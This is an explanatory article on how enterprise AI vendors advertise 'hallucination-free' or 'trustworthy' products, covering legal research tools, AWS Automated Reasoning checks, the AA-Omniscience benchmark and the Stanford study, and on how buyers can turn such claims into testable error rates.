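# Claims of trustworthy AI in enterprise marketing and how buyers can verify them

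## What vendors promise and why buyers cannot easily check it

Enterprise AI is software built on AI models that companies sell to other organisations for use in their work. Law firms buy it to search case law, insurers to answer customers, and engineering firms to look up technical standards. Most of these products run on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and write by predicting a likely next fragment, one at a time. These models can write fluent sentences that are false.

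A hallucination is an AI output that presents something false as true, including a false claim about what a source supports. Two forms matter especially to buyers. A fabrication cites a source, case or fact that does not exist, such as an invented court judgment. A misgrounding cites a real source that does not support the statement attached to it. A lawyer can catch a fabrication within a minute by looking up the case number, but has to read the case to catch a misgrounding.

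Hallucination puts customers off, so vendors try to reassure them in their advertising. Some promise that their product never or almost never hallucinates. Others promise that users can trace every answer to its source, or say that an outside body has certified or audited the company. The rest rely on broad words such as "trustworthy".

### The four kinds of claim

Scaled Cognition, a Californian AI lab that raised $100 million in June 2026, announced on 25 June that its model, APT, matches the conversational quality of leading models "while eliminating hallucinations" (Scaled Cognition, 2026). Vinod Khosla, whose firm led the investment, called it "a model that will not give you a wrong answer". The announcement gives no error rate for APT. Dina (2026), in *Scaled Cognition raises $100M led by Khosla*, called this a bold claim in a field built on probability. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported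 a milder claim on the day of the announcement. It wrote that APT retrieves existing records instead of generating new data, which the company says can reduce the risk of hallucinations. A buyer would want to know whether the sales contract will promise to eliminate hallucinations or only to reduce the risk of them.

Vendors who claim their AI almost never hallucinates usually give a number. IMN (2026), a business-intelligence company, announced on 17 February that its platform was more than 99% hallucination-free, based on internal tests.

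A vendor can also make "no hallucinations" true by limiting what the product does. TypeSafe AI made that claim when it launched a model called Jev in September 2026. Jev writes no text; it classifies, routes and scores. Neely (2026) pointed out in *TypeSafe AI Jev* that the claim is close to a guarantee by definition once a model can only choose from fixed labels. Jev can still choose the wrong label. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, TypeSafe's training goal is that answers to which the model assigns an 80% probability should be correct about 80% of the time. Even if the company reaches that goal, about one in five of those answers will be wrong.

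Claims of traceability are more modest and look easier to check. In April 2026 Accuris, which sells engineers access to technical standards, launched an assistant with the line "Every response is fully traceable", meaning that each answer cites particular clauses. An engineer can read the cited clause, which makes the answer easier to check than one with no source. But the link shows only that the clause exists. The engineer still has to judge whether it supports the answer, and Faizan and Alharthi (2026) note in *ProvenAI* that a citation does not confirm that the source meaningfully shaped the output.

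Some claims of trustworthy AI rely on certification by an outside party. Pega (2026), which makes workflow software, announced on 3 February that it had been certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. Pega said the certificate "shortens time to contract". The standard covers the company's processes, so the certificate does not measure how often the software gives a wrong answer.

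Four words come up constantly in claims of this kind, and vendors mix them up:

- Assurance is any process by which someone other than the buyer examines a system or a company and reports on it.
- Certification is the issue of a certificate stating that a company or product meets a standard.
- An attestation is an accountant's signed opinion on a company's controls, of which the SOC 2 report is the common example in software.
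- Accreditation is official recognition that a certifier is competent to certify others.

Salesforce's ISO 42001 announcement describes an audit of the company's own AI products, but calls it a "certification" in the headline and an "accreditation" in the text. Palindrome Technologies (2026) used "accreditation" correctly in April, when it announced that it had become an accredited certification body and could audit other companies. Maven AGI (2026), which sells customer-service AI, advertises a combined total of "nine independent certifications and attestations", so readers cannot tell from the number how many are certificates and how many are accountants' opinions.

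The broadest marketing terms are the hardest to check. Thomson Reuters, which publishes the legal database Westlaw, sells a legal assistant called CoCounsel as "fiduciary-grade AI". On 10 March, Thomson Reuters (2026) explained that the term means a system for settings where accuracy, accountability and trust are not optional. By 22 June, Thomson Reuters (2026) was printing the phrase with a trademark sign. LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Opens Early Access to the Next Generation of CoCounsel Legal* (2026) lists what the company says the standard requires: authoritative content from the first step of reasoning, a linked source for every citation, reasoning that a user can inspect, and no use of confidential data to train other companies' models. A buyer could check several of these, but none is an error rate. The closest is a claim by Ju, a Thomson Reuters writer, in the marketing article *Trusted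 legal AI tools to power research, drafting, and analysis*, that CoCounsel can extract contract data with at least 98% accuracy. Ju does not describe the test behind the figure.

### Why fetching documents helps, and where it fails

Vendors nearly always credit retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) when they explain why their product hallucinates less than a general chatbot. A RAG system fetches documents and then writes an answer from them. If a user asks about bankruptcy deadlines, RAG supplies the model with the relevant rule, so the model does not have to rely only on patterns learned in training.

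LexisNexis, the main rival of Thomson Reuters in legal publishing, has described fairly plainly how its assistant, Lexis+ AI, works. *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations* (Wellen, 2024) lists five steps. The system searches by matching both words and meaning, favours recent material, ranks the results with the publisher's own signals about each case, brings forward the most authoritative cases and courts, and finally confirms that the cases it cites are real. The last step targets fabrication. None of the five steps, as Wellen describes them, compares the sentence in the answer with what the cited case holds, which is the check that would reveal a misgrounding.

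The design can fail at every stage. The search may return the wrong document. *Beyond Zero Hallucination AI*, an article by the AI infrastructure vendor Prem AI, lists the common causes: the query misses the relevant text, the software that splits documents into passages separates a clause from the condition that qualifies it, or the ranking puts a superseded version first. The system may also retrieve the right documents and misread them. Given a 2023 policy and a 2026 amendment, with nothing to mark which one prevails, a model will often blend them into a rule that matches neither. Where the retrieved text does not cover the question, the model may fill the gap from its training, for example by inventing penalties under an amendment that was never passed. Prem AI adds that retrieval failures and writing failures look identical from outside, so teams often repair the wrong part.

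The vendors' engineers do not dispute much of this. Harvey, a legal AI company, wrote in *BigLaw Bench* (2024) that models can still hallucinate even when they have the correct documents, and that tasks requiring reasoning over several long documents were the most vulnerable. Stanford researchers who tested legal research tools also concluded in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) that RAG appears to improve the answers but hallucination persists at significant levels.

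### How legal vendors changed their wording

Legal technology companies made bold written promises early on, so a record survives. Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of court decisions in which a party relied on AI-hallucinated material. Vaquill AI (2026) reported that the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. Charlotin had noticed that lawyers explaining themselves to judges often say a vendor had reassured them. One wrote that Eve, a maker of legal drafting software, had given assurances about its safeguards in training sessions at the firm. For *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (LLRX, 2026), Charlotin went through archived copies of vendors' web pages, expecting to find that companies had once promised hallucination-free products and later retreated.

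In October 2023, LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI with "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, as LawNext reported in *LexisNexis Rolls Out Lexis+ AI for General Availability* (2023). The following spring, Serena Wellen, a vice president of the company, defended the phrase in a blog post, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*. The post originally promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", but it also said that "our promise is not perfection", that no tool can deliver complete accuracy, and that users should check any citation without a link. The promise therefore covers only linked citations, and it does not specify whether "hallucination-free" means that the cases exist or that they also support the text. The Stanford preprint *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) quoted the claim beside similar ones from Casetext and Thomson Reuters, and noted that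 none of the three companies had provided clear evidence.

The post is still at the same web address, but its title now says "Trustworthy" instead of "Hallucination-Free". The opening paragraph is gone, and the promise is now that linked citations are "verified and reliable". The British version, Wellen's *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Linked Legal Citations*, keeps the old opening sentence but omits "hallucination-free" from its quotation of the launch announcement. The Australian version still had the original text when Charlotin looked. Meanwhile, at least one American litigant had cited the original paragraph to a court as a reason for trusting the product, and the court fined the lawyer $3,500. By August 2025, LexisNexis (2025) was telling users to vet every linked citation thoroughly before putting it in a filing.

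Casetext, which built CoCounsel, said the product "does not make up facts, or 'hallucinate'". Thomson Reuters bought Casetext in August 2023 and later marketed CoCounsel as reducing hallucinations, asking users to verify everything. CourtAid, a small vendor, claimed in December 2023 to eliminate the potential for hallucination and does not seem to have repeated the claim. UnlikelyAI led its marketing with "hallucination-free" in mid-2025 and then dropped the term.

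Until mid-2024, the research company vLex had a passage on the main page for its assistant Vincent headed "Safeguarding against hallucination", which promised that only real cases would appear. Charlotin found that the company later moved to the slogan "trust but verify". But LawNext's *vLex Fastcase Unveils Beta Version* (2023) shows that vLex was already using both messages at the October 2023 launch. One company representative said that the name of the game was trust but verify, and another said that confining answers to the search results "solves the hallucination problem".

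Harvey never seems to have promised hallucination-free output, and it published figures. In its own tests in October 2024, its assistant hallucinated in about 1 in 500 claims, compared with 1 in 150 for Anthropic's Claude and 1 in 75 for Google's Gemini. Harvey defines a hallucination narrowly, as a factual claim that a source of truth can disprove, and measures errors of understanding or reasoning separately. It also computes the rate per sentence, so the chance that a long answer contains at least one error is much higher than 1 in 500. Still, Harvey gave buyers a definition and a rate they can dispute, which is more than most vendors offered.

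Charlotin concluded that his hunch was only partly right, because careful operators were as numerous as the overclaimers and ambiguous hedgers combined. His evidence is limited to written marketing on the web, and he suspects that salespeople and trainers were rather more optimistic in person, as the Eve story suggests. The archive held too little about Legora, another vendor, for him to judge it. He warns against citing the 2024 Stanford results as if they described current tools, which he considers much better. He looked only at legal technology, so his hope that the remaining boasts will fade may not apply to customer service, where Scaled Cognition made its claim a month after his review.

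"Trust but verify" is a more defensible claim than "hallucination-free", but it leaves the checking to the customer. Prem AI argues that if a person must check every output against its source, the buyer has turned skilled work into proofreading, often at a higher total cost. How much checking the product needs depends on how often it is wrong, and buyers can't learn that from the slogan.

### What the buyer gets to see

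The vendor knows its system's error rate, or could find it out from its logs, complaints and internal test results. The buyer typically gets a demonstration on questions that the vendor chose. Even with fair questions, a short demonstration is weak evidence, because a system that gets one answer in twenty wrong will get through ten questions without an error about 60% of the time.

Vendors themselves acknowledge that AI errors can be hard to spot. Dan Roth, the chief executive of Scaled Cognition, recalled AI systems that held spectacular conversations but were making grievous errors, which his team discovered when it looked at the data. Its technology chief, Dan Klein, said the biggest difficulty is mistakes that "look completely correct". Salesforce's *Less Hallucinations, More Trust* concedes that demonstrations and laboratory results are no longer enough for buyers. It reports that AI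 agents in Salesforce's simulated customer-service environment succeeded less than 65% of the time at operating the software, even with guidance.

Experts can also miss errors that read as fluently as correct answers. In October 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of the price of a $440,000 government report that contained fabricated academic citations and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte had used generative AI in preparing the report, and its reviewers did not stop the errors before delivery.

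In *Would you hire the lawyer who just got sanctioned for using AI?*, which Fortune (2026) also ran in May, LexisNexis argues that buyers should judge a legal AI tool by what it is built on and whether a lawyer can trace and verify its output, rather than by how it performs on a benchmark. Traceability is worth having, but this advice suits a seller because a buyer who follows it would not ask how often tracing turns up a mistake.

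Daniel Ho, one of the Stanford researchers, told Lerner, a legal technology reporter at Law360, that without a way to compare products, "you just have to make your way through a set of marketing claims". Ho advised law firms to use their purchasing power to make vendors benchmark their products in public.

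## Turning a marketing claim into a statement that can be tested

Ho's advice applies only to claims specific enough to benchmark, and most vendor claims are not. "Hallucination-free" can't be tested until someone defines a hallucination and decides whether to count them per answer, sentence or citation. Buyers can do this before they speak to the vendor. The testable claim usually fits in one long sentence that gives the product version, the kind of question asked, the number of answers, sentences or citations checked, the maximum number of errors, the kind of error, who counted them and when. Marketing claims typically include one or two of these details.

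### Filling in the blanks

A buyer can start by defining what counts as an error, because vendors define it very differently. Harvey counts only factual claims that a source can disprove. Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarises patient records, advertised a rate for "severe" hallucinations. A law firm buying a research tool would probably want to count fabrications, citations that don't support the claims they are attached to, and wrong statements of the law. It should write down an example of each, so that two people grading the same answer will usually agree.

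The denominator of an error rate can be answers, sentences, citations or something narrower. Harvey's 1 in 500 is a share of sentences. If errors fall at random, about 1 in 25 answers of 20 sentences would contain at least one error. Real errors probably cluster in the harder answers, which would lower that share, but the example shows how far apart two accurate figures for one product can be.

The buyer also needs to know what kind of questions the vendor used in its tests, because a test made up only of questions with correct premises won't show whether a tool notices a false one. Stanford's researchers included some questions with false premises when they tested legal tools. Legal Dive describes one example, in which they asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the same-sex marriage case, though she had joined the majority. One tool accepted the premise and added that the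 case was about copyright.

A test needs a separate rule for refusals. Suppose a product answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 5 wrong and declines the other 35. Its vendor can correctly report an error rate of either 5% (of all questions) or 7.7% (of the questions it answered). The buyer can't tell from either rate that users got no answer about a third of the time, so the buyer should ask for the refusal rate separately.

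A testable claim needs to include the version, the date and the name of whoever did the measuring, because a published rate can change in an afternoon. OpenAI announced its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement. Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2% in the first copies, 2% by 5:20 that afternoon, and 4.2% again by the following evening. The rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the run, and that its fixes were meant to give the best estimate of the model customers would get. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that the technical document accompanying the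 model did not give the number of test items behind the hallucination rate.

A model's test score can depend on its settings, even when an outsider does the testing. The foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, scored Astra at 99.9% with a particularly powerful set of tools around the model and at 63% with the standard set. A buyer should therefore ask which version and settings produced a score, and check that the product on sale uses the same settings.

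The last thing to look for is a word that excludes cases from the count. "Up to 99%" is true of a product that reached 99% once and did worse everywhere else. "Linked" excludes every citation without a link. OpenAI similarly stated in a disclaimer to its announcement that the scores were the maximum at any effort setting. The simplest test is to delete the word and ask whether the vendor would still make the claim.

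### LexisNexis: "hallucination-free linked legal citations"

LexisNexis has since dropped this wording from its American site, but it is still good to practise on because the company explained what it meant. Jeff Pfeifer, its chief product officer for the United States, Canada, Ireland and the United Kingdom, responded to the Stanford study in a statement that Legal Dive printed. He said that "linked" means a user can review the reference through a hyperlink, and that a citation without a link is one the company could not validate against its own data.

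That fills in most of the blanks. The unit is the citation, the denominator is linked citations only, and the error is a reference that does not exist in the LexisNexis collection. The claim becomes "Every linked citation points to a case or statute that exists." Anyone can test this by opening the links, but a system that adds a link only after finding the document should pass nearly every time because of how it creates links.

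The restated claim doesn't cover whether the cited case supports the sentence, whether the case is still good law, or whether the answer as a whole is right. The Stanford researchers also asked which standard applies to abortion regulations under the US Constitution. One tool answered with the undue burden test from *Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in *Dobbs* in 2022. Because *Casey* is a real case, a link to it would open and the answer would count as free of hallucinated citations, even though it misstates the law. The researchers wrote that a citation may be hallucination-free only "in the narrowest sense that the citation exists".

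A lawyer would also want two figures that the marketing phrase leaves out. One is the misgrounding rate, which is the percentage of sentences with a citation that the cited source fails to support. The other is the percentage of whole answers that are wrong. The vendor's claim could be true even if both rates were high, so a buyer has to ask for them separately. The buyer could also ask how often citations appear without a link, which Pfeifer called rare without giving a figure.

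### Amazon: "up to 99% verification accuracy"

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a feature called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a written policy. AWS launched it in August 2025 with two versions of the same claim. One announcement is titled *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). The other, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), has the wording "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". Neither announcement defines the percentage. The second wording most naturally means that the system recognises up to 99 of every 100 correct answers.

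The technique is unusual and worth following step by step. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a paper written mostly by Amazon staff, explain it in two stages. The first happens once for each policy:

1. The customer uploads a policy document, such as an airline's refund rules.
2. The system splits it into passages. A language model turns each passage into variables (for example, whether it is low season) and rules connecting them, written in a formal logic language.
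3. The system merges the passages into one set of rules. The customer's experts can then read the rules in structured English, correct them and run test cases. This review is optional.

The second stage happens every time the chatbot answers a question:

1. Three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises, which are the facts of the customer's situation, and a conclusion, which is what the answer says follows from them.
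2. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once, compares the translations. Under the default setting, the system reports an ambiguous translation unless all three agree.
3. The solver tests the conclusion against the rules. If the rules and premises force the conclusion, the verdict is Valid. If they rule it out, the verdict is Invalid. If they allow it to be either true or false, the verdict is Satisfiable. Premises that break the rules by themselves get the verdict Impossible.

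An and colleagues illustrate this with an invented park. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the fee with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of value and come in packs of five, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. Tax adds 10%. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in low season, and a chatbot says no. This is right if the senior uses no credits, because the visit then costs $35.75. But if the senior buys $15 of credits for $9, the total is $35.34. The solver returned Satisfiable and gave one example of each outcome. When asked to check the chatbot's answer, two of Anthropic's Claude models accepted it as correct.

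Amazon's paper reports that the system "exceeds 99% soundness", which is the closest published match to the advertised figure. Soundness here means the share of all decisions in which the system did not wrongly approve an answer. To measure it, An and colleagues took a public set of questions and answers about 59 documents and made some of the answers wrong, for instance by removing a condition or changing a yes to a no. This gave them 377 valid answers and 186 invalid ones. They ran each answer through the system three times, for 1,689 decisions, using rules that no person had reviewed.

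| | System said Valid | System gave any other verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of valid answers (1,131) | 169 | 962 |
| Checks of answers that were not valid (558) | 10 | 548 |

The system wrongly approved 10 of 1,689 answers, or 0.6%, so its soundness was 99.4%. But it confirmed only 169 of the 1,131 valid answers, or 14.9%, far short of detecting up to 99% of correct responses. Of its 179 Valid verdicts, 10 were wrong, about 1 in 18. The paper also reports ordinary accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, as 42.4%.

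An and colleagues defend their choice of measure by arguing that their customers, whose chatbots handle thousands of requests a day, want to know how likely any one request is to get a wrong approval. An unconfirmed answer is tolerable because the chatbot can revise it or pass the customer to a person. This is a reasonable argument for a guard on a refund desk, but a guard that approved nothing would score 100% on soundness. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, and they also report the share of valid answers the guard confirmed. The launch announcements gave only the 99% figure.

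The percentages also depend on the share of answers that are wrong. A third of the answers in the test were not valid, whereas a decent chatbot might be wrong a tenth of the time. If the same rates held for 1,000 answers from such a chatbot, the system would confirm about 134 of the 900 right ones and about 2 of the 100 wrong ones. A buyer would want to know what happens to the remaining 864 or so and who pays for handling them.

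When An and colleagues gave a language model the system's findings and let it rewrite its answers, the share the system judged Valid rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. The test used policies from six businesses, which people had helped to refine. Human review of the rules also seems to help a good deal. On Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of work raised soundness from 96.8% to 100% and the share of valid statements confirmed from 25% to 45.5%. That test had only 62 statements, 18 of them not valid, and the team had run some of the 62 while revising the rules, so the 100% should not carry much weight.

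The two Ryanair results also show the variation that "up to" left out. The same technology scored 96.8%, 99.4% and 100% on soundness, depending on the policy and on whether anyone had reviewed the rules. The paper notes that answers altered by hand or by formula may not resemble the mistakes language models make in practice.

AWS's documentation page *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes further limits. A Valid result covers only the parts of an answer that the policy's variables capture. In its example, a student writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether the note is genuine, the check may return Valid. The feature returns findings but doesn't block anything, so the customer's own software has to decide whether to show the answer, rewrite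 it or ask the user for more detail. It works only in American English.

The phrase "provable assurance" in the announcements is fair for the solver, whose conclusions follow strictly from the logic it receives. But language models write the rules and translate the answers, and they can misread either one. The wrong approvals in Amazon's test almost certainly came from those steps. A buyer could restate the claim this way: "On our own refund policy, after our staff have reviewed the rules, the system will wrongly approve at most 1 in 100 of our chatbot's answers and will confirm at least half of the correct ones." A vendor may well refuse to commit to the second figure, which would be useful to know before signing.

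### AA-Omniscience: a "hallucination rate" of 70%

Some rates make a product look worse than the reader would expect. AA-Omniscience is a widely quoted test of how much AI models know and whether they admit what they don't know. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched it in November 2025. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 difficult questions with short, exact answers, on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. The model gets no documents or search tools and is told to answer only if it is confident.

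A second AI model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks the requested decimal place, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply saying that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. The hallucination rate is then:

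hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The formula excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. That is a sensible way to measure whether a model declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer, but a reader who sees "70% hallucination rate" will probably think that 70% of the answers are false.

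To find how often a model on the test gives wrong answers, a buyer also needs its accuracy, the share of all questions it got right. Subtracting the accuracy from 100% and multiplying by the hallucination rate gives the share of all questions answered wrongly. For example, a model with 68.4% accuracy and a 70% hallucination rate fails to answer 31.6 questions in 100 correctly. It gives a wrong answer to 70% of those, or about 22, and declines or is only partly right on the other 9 or 10.

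The table applies it to three models from the 2025 paper.

| Model | Correct, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Published hallucination rate | Wrong as a share of correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 68 | 22 | 70% | 24% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 26% | 58% |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 81% | 56% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku and the model in the example give the same number of wrong answers, but Haiku has a rate of 26% and the other model has a rate of 70%. Haiku's published rate is much lower because it declined most of the questions it couldn't answer. When it did answer, it was wrong more often than right. Haiku might still suit a buyer who wants a model that stops to look something up when it can't answer, which is the use Jackson and colleagues suggest for models of this type, but it would not suit a buyer who wants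 answers from the model itself.

Models that answer very few questions can have the lowest hallucination rates. In September 2026, on the original questions, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* gave MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones per 100 questions. This score is harder to game, but a model that refused every question would still have scored zero and come fourth of the 36 models in the 2025 paper.

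In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with a new version of 3,000 questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed the 600 questions it had already published, along with questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models. It also added new questions and corrected ambiguous ones. It warns that the old and new scores are not directly comparable.

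In September, the most accurate model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at its maximum effort setting, with 67% accuracy and a net score of 43, which means about 24 wrong answers per 100 and a hallucination rate of about 73%. The current page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first at the same setting, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, which means about 12 wrong answers per 100 and a hallucination rate of about 57%. Both the model and the questions changed, so these figures don't show how much each contributed to the halving of wrong answers. Fable 5.2 is probably a real improvement, because Artificial Analysis reports that most models score lower on the new questions, and it attributes this to the change of questions.

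The model in the example above gets 4,104 of 6,000 questions right and 1,327 wrong. Suppose the test dropped 2,000 questions that the model always answers correctly. The same model would still get 1,327 wrong, but out of 4,000, so its wrong answers would rise from 22 to 33 per 100. Its hallucination rate would stay at 70%, because that rate doesn't count correct answers. New or rewritten questions can move the hallucination rate in either direction, so a change in the published figures may come entirely from changes to the questions.

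Artificial Analysis also replaced the AI model that grades AA-Omniscience, once in the first half of 2026 and again in August. It reported that scores rose slightly after the August update, which also covered other tests, because the grading had become more robust (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Even a current AA-Omniscience figure is a poor guide to how most enterprise products perform, because the test measures what a model recalls from training, while RAG products work from documents. If a vendor quotes the underlying model's rate, the buyer should ask for the same kind of figure for the product itself.

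### Questions for the vendor

Most of this fits in one email. It helps if the buyer also restates the claim there in their own words and asks the vendor to correct it.

- What do you count as an error? Please send a few answers that you counted as errors and a few borderline ones that you didn't.
- Is the rate a share of answers, sentences or citations, and what did you leave out of the total?
- How many items were in the test, and who chose them?
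- How did you score refusals and partial answers, and how common were they?
- Which version and settings did you test, when, and are they the ones we would get?
- Who graded the answers, and did they work for you?
- What was your worst result, as well as your best?

Vendors' replies are often informative even when they avoid the question. In his statement on the Stanford study, Pfeifer said that LexisNexis's own analysis suggested "a much lower rate of hallucination" but didn't give the rate. This may be true, but a buyer can't use it until the company supplies a number, a definition and a denominator. He also said that a platform released in late April had addressed many of the problems. Vendors say this about nearly every outside test, and they are often right because products improve quickly. A buyer can ask whether the vendor has run the same questions on the new version and what the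 results were.

All evaluations are noisy, which also limits what a vendor can claim from them. If a hallucination rate can move by a few points between runs, the difference between 2% and 4.2% is too small to advertise, and the vendor should be willing to give a range. When a vendor says that its checks are mathematically proven, the buyer should ask which step the proof covers and what produces the input to that step. The buyer should also not accept a certificate as an answer to a question about errors.

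A vendor's most reasonable excuse for not answering is that the error rate depends on the customer's documents and questions, and Amazon's results on different policies suggest that it does. But a vendor who says this in effect concedes that its advertised figure doesn't predict the buyer's results, so the buyer can ask for a trial on its own material.

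## What independent tests of vendors' claims have found

The vendor supplies the answers to those questions, so buyers can next look for an independent test. Few buyers can run such tests alone. According to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, the law firm Paul Weiss tested one product for nearly a year and a half without producing hard metrics, because checking the answers took so much effort that the firm could not easily measure any time saved.

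Two groups have run the main outside tests of legal research products. Researchers at Stanford chose which products to test, which led to a dispute over access. Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, tests only products whose vendors agree, and the largest vendors did not take part in its legal research study.

### The Stanford study

Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and four colleagues released *Hallucination-Free?* as a preprint in May 2024 and published a longer journal version in 2025. They tested three products built on RAG: LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. For comparison, they also gave the questions to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, without supplying any documents.

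The test had 202 questions. The team wrote or adapted 162 of them, and took 20 from a bar exam course and 20 from LegalBench, an existing set of legal test questions. There were four kinds:

- 80 general research questions, including the bar exam ones.
- 70 questions whose answer depends on the place or the date, such as whether employers in the Sixth Circuit must accommodate a disability that makes it hard to commute.
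- 30 questions of simple fact, such as who wrote a given opinion.
- 22 questions with a false premise. One asks for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have hit a solar panel.

The researchers preregistered the study on 22 March 2024, filing their questions with an outside body before they ran any of them. Without this step, a sceptic could suspect them of dropping the questions that the products answered well.

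The researchers graded every answer by hand. They first marked it correct, incorrect or a refusal. One false statement made an answer incorrect, but a partial answer with no errors counted as correct. They then checked the citations in the correct answers. Suppose the question is whether the Constitution protects same-sex marriage. "Yes", citing *Obergefell*, is accurate. "Yes", citing *Miranda*, a case about police questioning, is misgrounded. "Yes" with no citation is incomplete, as is a refusal. Incorrect and misgrounded answers counted as hallucinations.

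A fourth person regraded 48 answers using only the written instructions and agreed with the first grade on 85.4% of them. At that rate, two careful lawyers would put about one answer in seven in different categories, so differences of a few points in a table may come from the grading.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
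| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | over 17% | about half |

The last column can be calculated from the other three. Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI in the fourth column only because it rarely gave a usable answer. It searches articles by Thomson Reuters's lawyers instead of cases and statutes. All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 across the full set of questions.

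With 202 questions, the 95% range is roughly 12% to 23% for Lexis+ AI and 27% to 40% for Westlaw, so the gap is too large to be luck. Part of it comes from length, because Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more chances to contain a false statement. If Lexis+ AI wrote answers as long as Westlaw's at its current error rate per word, its figure in the last column would rise from 21% to about 31%. Westlaw's was 44%, so length probably explains a bit less than half of the difference.

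Many of the errors would be hard to notice. Westlaw cited a Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court held. It also reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which a state court cannot do. Lexis+ AI presented a Missouri ban on camping on state land as current law and linked to the decision that struck it down. When the researchers asked it for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, it returned a real case by a different judge.

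Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, while reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's. These reasoning errors often occurred even when the model had the right document, so a better search engine would not fix them.

The products mostly handled false premises well and were more accurate on those questions than on any other kind, so Ask Practical Law AI's mistake about Justice Ginsburg's supposed dissent was not typical.

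### The dispute with the vendors

The preprint originally covered only Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4. Critics soon objected that the comparison was unfair, because Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research is the Thomson Reuters product that competes with Lexis+ AI. Greg Lambert, of the law firm Jackson Walker, put the Ginsburg question to the Westlaw tool and got the right answer. Thomson Reuters said that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for research on primary law.

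Daniel Ho, the study's senior author, told LawSites, a legal technology blog, that his team had asked three times for access to the Westlaw tool and never got it. The researchers also pointed out that Thomson Reuters marketed the Practical Law database for general legal research. Thomson Reuters then gave them access to the Westlaw tool, and they ran the same questions on it on 23–27 May and added it to the study as a third product. It hallucinated nearly twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI but gave more than twice as many accurate answers, so the critics were right that the first version had understated what Thomson Reuters' tools could do.

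Much of the remaining disagreement was about definitions. Mike Dahn, head of product management for Westlaw, said in an interview that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero", but in context he mainly meant made-up cases and statutes. Stanford's 33% figure also includes wrong statements of law and real cases that don't support the text, so both claims could be true. Pfeifer of LexisNexis, who claimed a much lower rate, likewise said that the researchers had taken a wider view of hallucination. Neither company published a test that would allow the figures to be compared.

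The vendors could have made a better argument, that the questions were deliberately hard. The researchers concede in *Hallucination-Free?* that their figures do not estimate how often the tools make errors in ordinary use, since only the vendors know what lawyers actually ask. They were testing whether RAG had solved hallucination, as the marketing suggested. A hard test is fair to a vendor that promises to eliminate errors, because a single counterexample refutes that promise, but it is less fair to one that promises only to reduce them.

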